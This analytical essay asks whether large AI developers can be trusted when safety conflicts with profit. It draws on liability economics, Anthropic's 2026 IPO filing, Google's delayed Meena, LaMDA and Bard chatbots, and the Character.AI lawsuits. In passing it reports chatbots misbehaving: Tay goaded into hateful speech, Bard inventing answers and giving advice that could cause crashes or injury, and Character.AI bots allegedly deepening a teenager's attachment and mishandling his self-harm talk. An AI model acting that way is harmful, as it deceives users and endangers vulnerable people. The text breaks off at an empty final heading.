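# Whether large AI developers can be trusted when safety conflicts with profit

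## Why the safer choice can cost an AI developer money

A few companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These large developers have the money and computing power to train frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability of their time. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. A model that can write software at a professional level may also be able to help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, and its developer can't fully predict how it will behave. Someone therefore has to judge when a new model is safe enough for the public to use. The company that built the model usually makes that judgment, and it starts earning money from the model once it decides the model is safe enough.

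### The release decision

Before a new model goes on sale, staff test what it can do and what harm it could cause or help someone cause. Senior executives then decide whether and how to release it, with advice from safety staff and sometimes with the board observing. They can sell the model to everyone, offer it to a few chosen customers, add safeguards so that it refuses certain requests, hold it back for more testing, or drop it. Dropping it is the extreme case, and more often they choose between releasing it now and releasing it a few weeks or months later.

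The company itself writes many of the rules for this decision. Self-regulation means that a company or industry writes, applies and enforces its own rules without being legally required to. In AI it rests largely on two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card, or model card, is a report the developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The company writes both, can later rewrite the framework, and has a good deal of freedom over what goes into the card.

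Trusting a company here means relying on it even though it could act otherwise and nobody outside can fully check what it does. Someone who reads in a system card that a model passed its tests usually can't rerun those tests, see unpublished results, or find out how much the executives argued about them. Trust matters most when safety and profit conflict, because when both favor the same choice, a greedy company and a conscientious one will do the same thing.

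Releasing early pays. A new model brings in revenue from the day it goes on sale, and people who build their work around it may not bother to switch when a rival catches up. Researchers like to work where the best models are. Investors pay more for a company that seems to be ahead. (Google, which kept its early chatbots from the public for years, let a rival get there first.)

Releasing a bad product can also cost a developer money. The company may lose customers, staff, investors or political goodwill if its reputation suffers. People harmed by the product can sue, and a bad enough accident may lead politicians to pass laws that bind the company for years. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that the dangers of its models could expose it to product liability and harm to its reputation, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s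 business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026).

### The company's sum and everyone else's

An executive who cared only about the company's money could set these gains and losses against each other. Let G be what the company gains by releasing now rather than later. Let p be the probability that releasing now causes an accident which waiting would have prevented, and let L be what that accident would cost the company itself. The company delays only if

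p × L > G

People outside the company would do the sum differently. Let H be the whole harm from the accident, to everybody, the company included. Society as a whole is better off with a delay if

p × H > G

The second line is a version of a standard rule in the economics of accidents. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) states that someone should engage in a risky activity only if the benefit exceeds the probability of an accident under proper care multiplied by the harm it would cause.

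The two sums are the same except that one uses H and the other uses L. The gap between H and L is an externality, a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. In the textbook example, a factory owner saves the price of a filter and the smoke makes the neighbours cough.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer stands to gain $3 billion by releasing a model now. Early release has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of harm, but the company can lose at most $100 billion. Its expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, which is less than the $3 billion gain, so it releases the model, even if it has no ill intent and calculates correctly. Society's expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which is more than $3 billion, so waiting is better for society.

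By both sums, release is the better choice if the chance of the accident, p, is below 0.3%, and delay is better if it is above 3%. In the fairly wide range between, the company releases a model that everyone else would want it to hold. The decision-makers will rarely know p to within a factor of ten, and the people best placed to estimate it work for the company.

The example assumes that early release is worth no more to society than to the company, which could easily be wrong. Customers normally get more out of a product than they pay for it, and if a model speeds up medical research, the benefit may go mostly to people who never pay the developer. If early release were worth $12 billion to the world, the $10 billion expected loss would no longer justify waiting. Early release can also be worth less to society than to the company. When a company releases early to take customers from a rival,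 a large part of its $3 billion gain is the rival's loss, so society gains much less than $3 billion.

The decision also depends on how much the company itself could lose. If the chance of an accident is 1%, a $3 billion gain is worth the risk only if the accident would cost the company less than $300 billion. If it would cost more, even a purely selfish company would wait. So a developer with more to lose may be more careful, even if the character of the people who run it is the same.

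### A firm cannot pay more than it owns

The obvious fix is to make the developer pay for all the harm it causes. If courts could charge it the full $1 trillion, L would equal H and the two sums would be the same.

Shavell's paper explains why liability fails to deter a party that can cause more harm than it can pay for. Such a party is called judgment-proof, because its victims can win in court but can't collect all they are owed. In his example, someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that creates a liability of $30,000, because he loses everything he has either way. Shavell also imagined an electric utility with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build a plant that it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on running it safely. For an AI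 developer, the equivalent mistakes are releasing a model too early and testing it too little.

How bad the problem gets depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, an injurer pays whenever it causes an accident. In Shavell's model, an injurer with few enough assets then takes no care, and care rises as assets rise. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less than due care. A firm that meets the standard owes nothing, so meeting it can be worthwhile even for a firm that could not cover the whole harm. This should give AI developers, who are rich, some reason to take due care. But the rule works only if courts can identify due care, and they have had little chance to work out what it requires for a frontier model.

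An insurer can pay for harm when the firm can't, but Shavell found that a firm with too few assets has little reason to buy insurance. For the man with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium on a $100,000 policy would cover losses he would never have paid himself. Governments can make insurance compulsory. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005), Shavell concluded that this tends to improve the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful the firm is, and weakens it when they can't.

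For AI, insurance cover may not exist. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could underwrite, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The same document refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), and if humanity went extinct there would be no court to award damages.

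L includes more than lawsuits, because a company can also lose its customers and its best staff. But those losses have the same limit, since shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth.

### What Anthropic has at stake

Anthropic's prospectus provides real figures to compare with the invented ones. On 26 October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a public sale of shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, but its investors still want to know where its money comes from.

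More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, a Turkish newspaper's account of the company's filing. It is unclear which quarter the newspaper meant. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, citing an amended filing of 2 November, reported revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third, so the new models earned at least $9 billion or at least $13 billion in three months, depending on the quarter. A delay wouldn't forfeit all of that, since many customers would keep paying for the older model. If a three-month delay cost Anthropic 25% of that revenue, it would lose between $2.3 billion and $3.4 billion. The $3 billion in the example is therefore about the right size for a company like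 this one, though the lost profit would be somewhat less than the lost revenue.

Customers can also leave. Muppidi and Hirsch noted that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers have no long-term contract. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download for free trail paid ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak. A company that delays releasing a finished model by three months could lose most of the time before a comparable free model appears.

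Anthropic has also promised to spend heavily on the chips and data centres that train and run its models, and press reports give different totals. The newest, from the amended filing, is $895.4 billion, of which $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030 and $69.8 billion within twelve months of 30 September. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that this total excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD, because those deals have no fixed dollar amount. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft, gives an earlier figure of $518 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) gives a much narrower count that stops at June 2030.

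| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of its commitments in the amended filing | The Standard |
| Up to $807 billion | A New York Times tally of contracts in the October filing, including some that Anthropic can cancel | Muppidi and Hirsch |
| At least $518 billion | Expected spending with six partners over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use | CNA |
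| At least $417 billion | Commitments since late 2025 to rent chips and servers | Yeni Şafak |
| At least $265.6 billion | Fixed or minimum-guaranteed payments through June 2030 | IBTimes UK |

The $417 billion is probably the best estimate of what Anthropic must pay whatever happens. It matches the sum of the deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the chipmaker Broadcom, which CNA described as payable regardless of use or largely non-cancellable. Anthropic can end its largest other deal, for computing power from Elon Musk's SpaceX, from 2027 with 90 days' notice.

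Strictly, a bill that Anthropic must pay whether it releases a model in March or in June is not part of G. Anthropic could also afford to wait a while. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times, and raised $81 billion more from its share sale in November, as Krudy reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). But its commitments make a long slowdown dangerous, so the company could survive one late model much more easily than a policy of releasing late. The $69.8 billion due within a year slightly exceeds a full year of revenue at the third-quarter pace, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimated that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the spending to pay off.

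In its filing to go public, Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not ..." (quoted in Yeni Şafak). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, and the warning includes no estimate of how much progress or money Anthropic would lose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close and fairly hostile reading of the filing, thought Anthropic had if anything played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound more like a normal company.

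The share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, fifteen times the most that the company in the example could lose. With a 1% chance of an accident and $3 billion to gain by going ahead, Anthropic would wait if it expected the accident to destroy more than a fifth of its value, which a trillion-dollar disaster might well do. But Anthropic can't lose more than it is worth, and that limit matters again for rarer and larger accidents. If the chance were one in a thousand, Anthropic would have to stand to lose $3 trillion, twice its value, before waiting made financial sense. Society would still have good reason to wait if the accident would do $10 trillion of harm.

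A company with a high valuation also has more to lose by falling behind. The Standard reported that some investors had valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion before seeing its finances and at about $1.5 trillion afterwards. Quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 145% to 45%. Slower growth may not explain the whole drop, since investors were nervous about AI companies in general that autumn. But Anthropic's paper value fell by five times the example's maximum loss without any accident, and an executive considering holding back a model will remember that too.

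## Google's unreleased chatbots, 2018 to 2023

Google had a chatbot that could hold a conversation nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Apart from one tightly limited trial, it kept that chatbot and its successor from the public until ChatGPT had become a hit, then hurried to release one. Google therefore faced nearly the same decision twice under the same chief executive, first when it had little to lose by waiting and later when waiting seemed to threaten its main business.

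### A side project and a set of principles

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Department of Defense identify and track potential drone targets. Google dropped the project and promised not to put its AI into weapons. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also announced seven AI principles, which included limiting unfair bias and making AI tools accountable to people and "built and tested for safety". Consumers also complained that year about a demonstration of Duplex, a Google system that phoned restaurants to book tables without disclosing that it was a bot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a reprint of a Washington Post report.

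Around the same time, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, began building a chatbot as a side project. Much of what outsiders know about what happened to it comes from Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report. De Freitas and his later partner, Noam Shazeer, declined to be interviewed for the report. It relies on Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's first product manager, on a Google spokesman, and on unnamed sources.

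Some of De Freitas's colleagues worried about the project because of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016. Microsoft took Tay down in less than a day, after users goaded it into supporting Hitler and calling for a race war.

Google first described the project, called Meena, publicly in January 2020. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) reported that Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and had learned from 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. To measure how human it seemed, they collected 100 conversations with it and had workers judge whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. For example, "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit many other remarks. The score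 was the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

The researchers added the specificity question because a bot can make sense while giving only vague replies. They built a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". On a fixed set of prompts, 70% of its replies made sense and none were specific, so averaging the two gave it a score of 35%. Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people and about 56% for the best existing chatbots in the comparison.

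There was some reason to doubt the score. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), a paper on a competing system, objected that Google employees had held the conversations and knew which bot they were talking to (some opened with "Hi Meena!"). Google also released neither the model nor its test questions. A bigoted reply could be sensible and specific, so a high score did little to address Google executives' worries.

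Meena's builders wanted to release it, even if only in a limited way. OpenAI had recently done something similar with its model GPT-2, giving a version to researchers but not to the public. Google's leadership refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness, Nemade told the Journal. The spokesman said only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that Google had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years.

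### LaMDA and the people who left

Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped invent the transformer, the type of model also behind ChatGPT. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, more than fifty times as many as Meena, according to *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on the system.

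The paper also reported that making the model bigger improved the quality of its conversation more than its safety or factual accuracy. Google's researchers got better results on safety by training a classifier to filter out bad replies, and on accuracy by letting the model consult a search system, a calculator and a translator. So the safety objection had some technical basis, since scale alone wasn't solving the problem.

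From 2020, De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get the chatbot into Google Assistant, a voice assistant with more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives did not go as far as a public demo. They turned the pair down several times, at least once saying that the program did not meet company standards for safety and fairness, according to the Journal's unnamed sources.

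While Google was citing its principles, it was also in conflict with people it had hired to study AI ethics. Timnit Gebru, who led the ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models such as LaMDA. Gebru said Google fired her in late 2020 for refusing to retract the paper and then complaining about it to colleagues. Google said it hadn't fired her and that the paper wasn't rigorous enough. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, after accusing her of breaking its code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal account. Gebru later said of her team's influence on products: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting."

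In May 2021 Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics group. A week later Pichai went on stage and played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as if it were the planet Pluto and a paper airplane, but nobody outside Google could talk to it. People whom the Journal didn't name said that De Freitas and Shazeer were frustrated and prepared to leave, and that Pichai personally asked them to stay but wouldn't promise a release. The two men left in late 2021 to found Character.AI. Shazeer has said much less about leaving. In a video interview he said the chatbot had caused "a bit of a stir" at Google and that he and De Freitas decided they would probably have more luck launching things as a startup.

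In August 2022, Google let some people try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, but only in structured scenarios, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google fired that year after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company had considered a release at its May conference but dropped the idea when his claims caused controversy internally.

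### Reputational risk, then code red

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people used it in its first five days. At a staff meeting in December, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google had to move conservatively because of its size and "reputational risk", according to a CNBC report recounted in The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Dean said Google had more to lose from wrong answers than a small startup did (Slashdot, *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*, quoting the same report). He also warned that such systems make things up when unsure, but conceded that chatbots answer "a need that people seem to have" (9to5Google, 2022).

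That same month, Google reversed course. Pichai took nine days to change the company's agenda and decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Management declared a "code red", which Grant and Metz first reported in the same newspaper in December 2022. They also reported that Pichai had reassigned staff from research, trust and safety, and elsewhere to help build new AI products. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned to advise, and the company planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023, according to Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2023).

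Google also moved to speed up its reviews, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of an April 2023 New York Times report. The company proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing potential harms. Kent Walker, its top lawyer, told the council of executives that reviewed new technology to fast-track AI projects. Jen Gennai, who directed the group responsible for applying the AI principles, attended the meeting. In a recording that the Times reviewed, she summarized Walker's message for her staff: "'This is the company priority.' 'What are your concerns? Let's get in line.'" She added that some executives at the meeting said they would keep to safety standards.

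Google scored products on several measures before release, and Gennai told her group in December that some of the thresholds could drop. Child safety still had to reach 100%, but she said a product might be ready at "80, 85 percent, or something" on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. This account comes from Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg report based on documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

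Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. It ran on LaMDA, the model that executives had kept from the public, and went first to "trusted testers" (Fortune, 2023). Two days later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value. An advertisement had shown Bard making a factual error when asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope one could tell a nine-year-old about (Olson, 2023, *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*).

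The error probably wasn't the only reason Alphabet's shares fell. The EastAfrican's *Alphabet shares dive after Google’s chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023), a Reuters report, also blamed a company event that failed to dazzle investors, who were already worried that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, which had just put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. So investors punished Google that day both for being careless and for being behind. The mistake about the telescope hurt nobody, so Google, unlike a judgment-proof firm, lost much more than the harm it caused. The lesson for an executive was to avoid public mistakes, which only partly overlap with dangerous ones.

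Staff had been testing Bard as well. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted an internal message asking the company not to launch, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it. In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release.

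Accounts differ on what happened to that recommendation. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed it and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers weren't supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list. She told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some members of the public on 21 March. Bloomberg also reported that some employees considered Bard's safety checks sufficient and thought it was safer than its competitors.

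### Four explanations for the wait

Google said it held its chatbots back on principle. The best evidence for this comes from Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, because he spoke four weeks before ChatGPT came out, before Google had to explain why it was behind. *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that when he was asked about letting people mass-produce text without controls, he said it wouldn't be responsible "for us to be the people driving that". Nemade's account of why leadership turned Meena down also supports Google's explanation, as do three unnamed people who told the New York Times that Google had thought Meena too risky. The novelist Robin Sloan, who tested a writing tool built on LaMDA, believed that Google was being thoughtful.

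Google did not apply the same standard after ChatGPT's launch as before it. A company acting on principle should have, because the launch did not make LaMDA more truthful. The change could be defended on the grounds that a second chatbot adds less harm once millions of people are using the first, and Ghahramani's words leave room for following another company. But someone would have to make that argument openly and work out what the new standard should be. The reports instead describe an order from senior leadership and reviewers who felt that it had become futile to object. Two employees told Bloomberg that even in 2023, ethics reviews at Google were almost entirely voluntary outside a few areas such as research papers, cloud deals and sensitive subjects.

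The testimony for fear of embarrassment is more direct. Pichai and Dean gave it as a reason at the December meeting. Nemade said in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* that Google "thinks a lot about how something can damage its reputation". In October 2023 he told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that the main obstacles had been public relations and the memory of Tay. Employees told the Washington Post that new technology never became a product because of fears of bad publicity, for example if a model showed bias.

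This is consistent with Nemade's statement to the Journal, because he told the newspaper leadership's stated reasons for refusing Meena, while he told Kantrowitz what he thought was really holding the bot back. But he worked on the chatbot only until 2020, so he has no inside knowledge of the later decisions about LaMDA.

If embarrassment was the main worry, Google should have become less cautious once another company had taken the first round of criticism and taught the public to expect mistakes. TheWrap's commentary predicted this just after ChatGPT appeared. Bloomberg's sources said Google's leaders reasoned similarly, thinking the public might forgive the faults of products that Google called "experiments". Mollman (2023) argued that the Tay disaster contributed to Microsoft's lead over Google seven years later, so the lesson drawn from Tay may have been wrong.

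Many outsiders thought Google was protecting its search advertising. Digital ads brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and a person who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has little reason to click on an ad. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a competing startup, made this argument to Grant and Metz, and Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, made it on a podcast. Google employees told the Washington Post that a single answer took up space where ads could go, though they also mentioned liability for harmful or plagiarized answers. No executive has said on the record that Google held LaMDA back to protect its ads, but that is weak evidence that it didn't, since an executive who thought so would have had good reason to keep quiet.

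If Google was holding back its chatbots to protect search revenue, it would have waited until a rival threatened search and then released one quickly, whatever state it was in. Right after ChatGPT's launch, Lemoine predicted that if ChatGPT became a real threat, Google would "bite the bullet and release LaMDA", and he was roughly right. But this explanation doesn't fit the earliest refusals very well. In 2020 Google refused to give Meena to some outside researchers, although doing so would have lost it almost no ad clicks.

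Google may simply have doubted that a chatbot was worth the trouble. Its spokesman told the Journal that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product that people could safely use every day. Sloan trusted Google's motives but found the writing tool of little use. Dexter Thillien, a technology analyst, pointed out that wrong answers aren't great for a search engine. If Google had underestimated demand, ChatGPT's success would have given it a reason to change its mind. Dean's remark about a need that people seem to have sounds a little like such a change.

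Gebru's explanation combines several of these. She told the Washington Post that Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business incentive to risk its reputation, but that after ChatGPT it might see a threat to its core business and take the risk. In terms of the company's calculation in the previous section, the gain from early release, G, was small before November 2022 and the loss from an accident, L, was large. ChatGPT raised G sharply and may have lowered L a little by making the public more forgiving. It didn't change the chance that the chatbot would say something harmful. This explanation fits the timing better than principle does, and it also accounts for the early refusals that advertising doesn't explain.

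It is still uncertain whether Google would have released a chatbot if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. Nemade was convinced that Google would have held the technology back without that pressure, but Lemoine said that it had planned to release LaMDA fully at the end of 2022. Both men had left Google before the code red.

The loss of De Freitas and Shazeer is evidence that Google's caution was sincere. They left because Google wouldn't promise a release, even though Pichai had stepped in himself to try to keep them. A company that was just waiting for a convenient moment could have offered them a small public demo. Google may not have understood in 2021 how much it would lose by refusing, but it gave something up for caution before any rival had put it under pressure to release a chatbot.

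### What happened at Character.AI

In 2022, De Freitas and Shazeer released chatbots to the public, which Google had refused to let them do. Their app, Character.AI, let people create and talk to chatbots that played characters, from Socrates to a generic psychologist. Shazeer told the Washington Post that user data was invaluable, and that engagement had risen by more than 30% the first time he applied users' feedback.

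In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after developing a deep relationship with Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that the company had failed to take proper safety measures and to respond adequately when her son expressed thoughts of self-harm. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas brought similar cases. Character.AI asked a federal judge to dismiss Garcia's suit on constitutional free speech grounds, but the judge refused, according to HNGN's *Google and Character.AI to Resolve Multiple Lawsuits Over Teen Safety* (2026).

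By then the founders were back at Google, which had hired both men in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's technology, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. The families' lawyers also named Google as a defendant.

In January 2026 Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, 2026). They didn't disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (The Daily Record, 2026) notes that the settlements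 may have given the families what they needed, but may also keep courts from ruling on who is liable for what a chatbot says. Such a ruling would have shown other developers how much care the law requires of them.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A year later it was bankrupt, after lawsuits and serious trouble earning revenue, according to Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

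### Whether the caution was right

Character.AI's history makes Google's early caution look better than it did in 2023, when many people in the industry saw it as a blunder. Before Bard's launch, Gennai's team had listed the harms it expected from chatbots, including harm to users who become emotionally attached. The families alleged a very similar harm. One might also expect this harm if a company tunes a companion chatbot to keep people talking, because more conversation isn't always good for the user.

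But no court decided that the chatbots caused the deaths, and Character.AI doesn't fairly represent what Google would have released. A Google chatbot in 2021 would probably have been stiffer, with far more lawyers and reviewers involved. Families have also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, which was never mainly a companion app. That suggests the risk isn't limited to one careless startup, though most of the conversations in those cases took place years after Google's decisions about Meena and LaMDA, with newer models and many more users.

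Google's delay also deprived the public of a tool that many people turned out to want. According to Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, OpenAI gained a real advantage by spending two years collecting ratings from users and training its models on them. Some researchers share OpenAI's view that a developer can only discover real-world harms by releasing a product. On this view, Google's reviewers were trying to predict harms that only public use could reveal. The view is plausible for wrong answers and clumsy jokes, but much less so when a company learns of a harm because a child has died.

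On balance, Google's refusal to release Meena in 2020 seems defensible, and so does some delay with LaMDA. The way the delay ended is harder to defend, because Google lowered its thresholds and, on one account, a warning from reviewers never reached the people who decided. If the original standard was too strict, Google had almost three years to say so and loosen it, but did so only in the weeks after a competitor's success.

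Google stayed cautious only as long as caution did little harm to its business. It may have been worried about its image, protecting its advertising business, or unconvinced that chatbots had a market, or it may have had real scruples that gave way under pressure. Distinguishing these motives would require seeing whether a developer still waits when it has a finished model, a serious doubt about the model's safety, and a rival already selling something similar.

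## The case for trusting developers: reputation, customers and mission

Defenders of the large developers give two reasons why a company may behave well. Bad behaviour would lose it customers, and the people who run it may care about something besides money. The first reason doesn't depend on anyone's character, so it should persuade even a reader who thinks that Google's caution was never sincere.

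### Why a selfish firm might keep its promises

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will deliver the quality it promised if no court will enforce the promise. They assumed that managers want only to get rich and "place no value on honesty per se". In their model, buyers can't judge a product's quality before they buy it, so a firm can sell a shoddy product at full price once. All customers learn of this by the next period and never trust the firm again.

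Klein and Leffler showed that the threat of losing customers isn't enough by itself to keep a firm honest. If competition has pushed the price down to what a good product costs to make, a firm that makes good products earns nothing above its costs. It has nothing to lose when its customers leave, so it will always cheat. Buyers can work this out too, and they refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality. A firm stays honest only if good products sell for more than they cost to make, which gives it a steady profit to protect.

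Let R be the profit an honest firm earns each year, K the profit it earns in the one year it cheats, and r the interest rate. If the firm earns nothing after cheating, it stays honest only if

K / R < (1 + r) / r

At an interest rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 21, so cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times the profit from a year of honest business.

The 1981 model assumes that customers always find out, which is generous. To relax that, let q be the probability that they find out, V the value today of the future profit the firm would then lose, and C the extra profit from cutting corners once. The firm keeps its quality up if

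q × V > C

Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year from customers who trust it. At 5% interest, that future profit is worth $200 million today. Cutting corners would save the firm $30 million once. If customers were certain to find out, the firm would lose $200 million to gain $30 million, so it would not cut corners. If they had only a one in ten chance of finding out, its expected loss would be $20 million, so it would. The firm gains from cutting corners only if the chance of discovery is below 15%. If it earned $20 million a year from its customers' trust, that threshold would fall to 7.5%, so a firm that profits more from trust has reason not to cut corners even when customers are less likely to find out.

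This argument resembles the earlier comparison between the cost of an accident and the gain from an early release, except that a company can lose money without an accident if its customers learn that it skipped a safety precaution.

Klein and Leffler also explained why a firm might buy advertising that tells customers nothing about the product. A firm loses what it spent on a brand if the brand is ruined, so buyers can treat the spending as evidence that the firm has something to lose. Anthropic's public statements about safety may work in a similar way, because a safety scandal would make it look worse than a company that had never promised much. When its shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first.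 Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

### What business customers pay for

Anthropic depends heavily on repeat business. In 2025 Amodei told Big Technology that most of Anthropic's revenue came from companies that put its models into their own products. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from just over 950 the year before, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. As a group, customers who had been with Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, even counting those who had cut back or left. If that business is profitable and lasts, V is very large.

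A few of these customers could hurt the company quickly. Two of them, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, supply about a fifth of its revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, that is about $3.4 billion a quarter. Buyers of that size can also afford to test what they buy, so they are more likely to notice if the company cuts corners.

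Amodei says safety is part of what business customers want. In an interview with Fortune, summarized in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he argued that businesses look for models that are easy to control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. This is plausible, since a bank has no use for an assistant that invents figures or ignores instructions. But the sales figures in Anthropic's prospectus show only that customers came back and spent more, which they might have done just because Claude writes good software.

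In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference in San Francisco that the world should trust AI companies to behave well because they "feel the magnitude of this", according to Martin's *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe* (2026). A researcher who had quit Anthropic had just warned that AI could "kill all humans" by the end of the decade, and Altman agreed that people were right to be afraid. But he said the companies would "slow down or stop" if they couldn't keep safety well ahead of what their models could do.

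Altman was asking people to trust the companies' consciences, which Klein and Leffler deliberately left out of their model. Shortly afterwards, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the argument from self-interest. He wrote that any developer that neglected alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) would fall behind, and that developers faced significant liability if their models caused harm.

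Zuckerberg's argument about liability is weaker than his argument about alignment, because a firm can't pay for more harm than it can afford. A coding assistant that does something other than what its user asked is a bad product, so developers have to solve at least part of the alignment problem to have anything to sell. Altman's promise has the merit of naming a condition under which OpenAI would stop, but OpenAI would also decide whether that condition had been met.

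### Harms that customers don't notice

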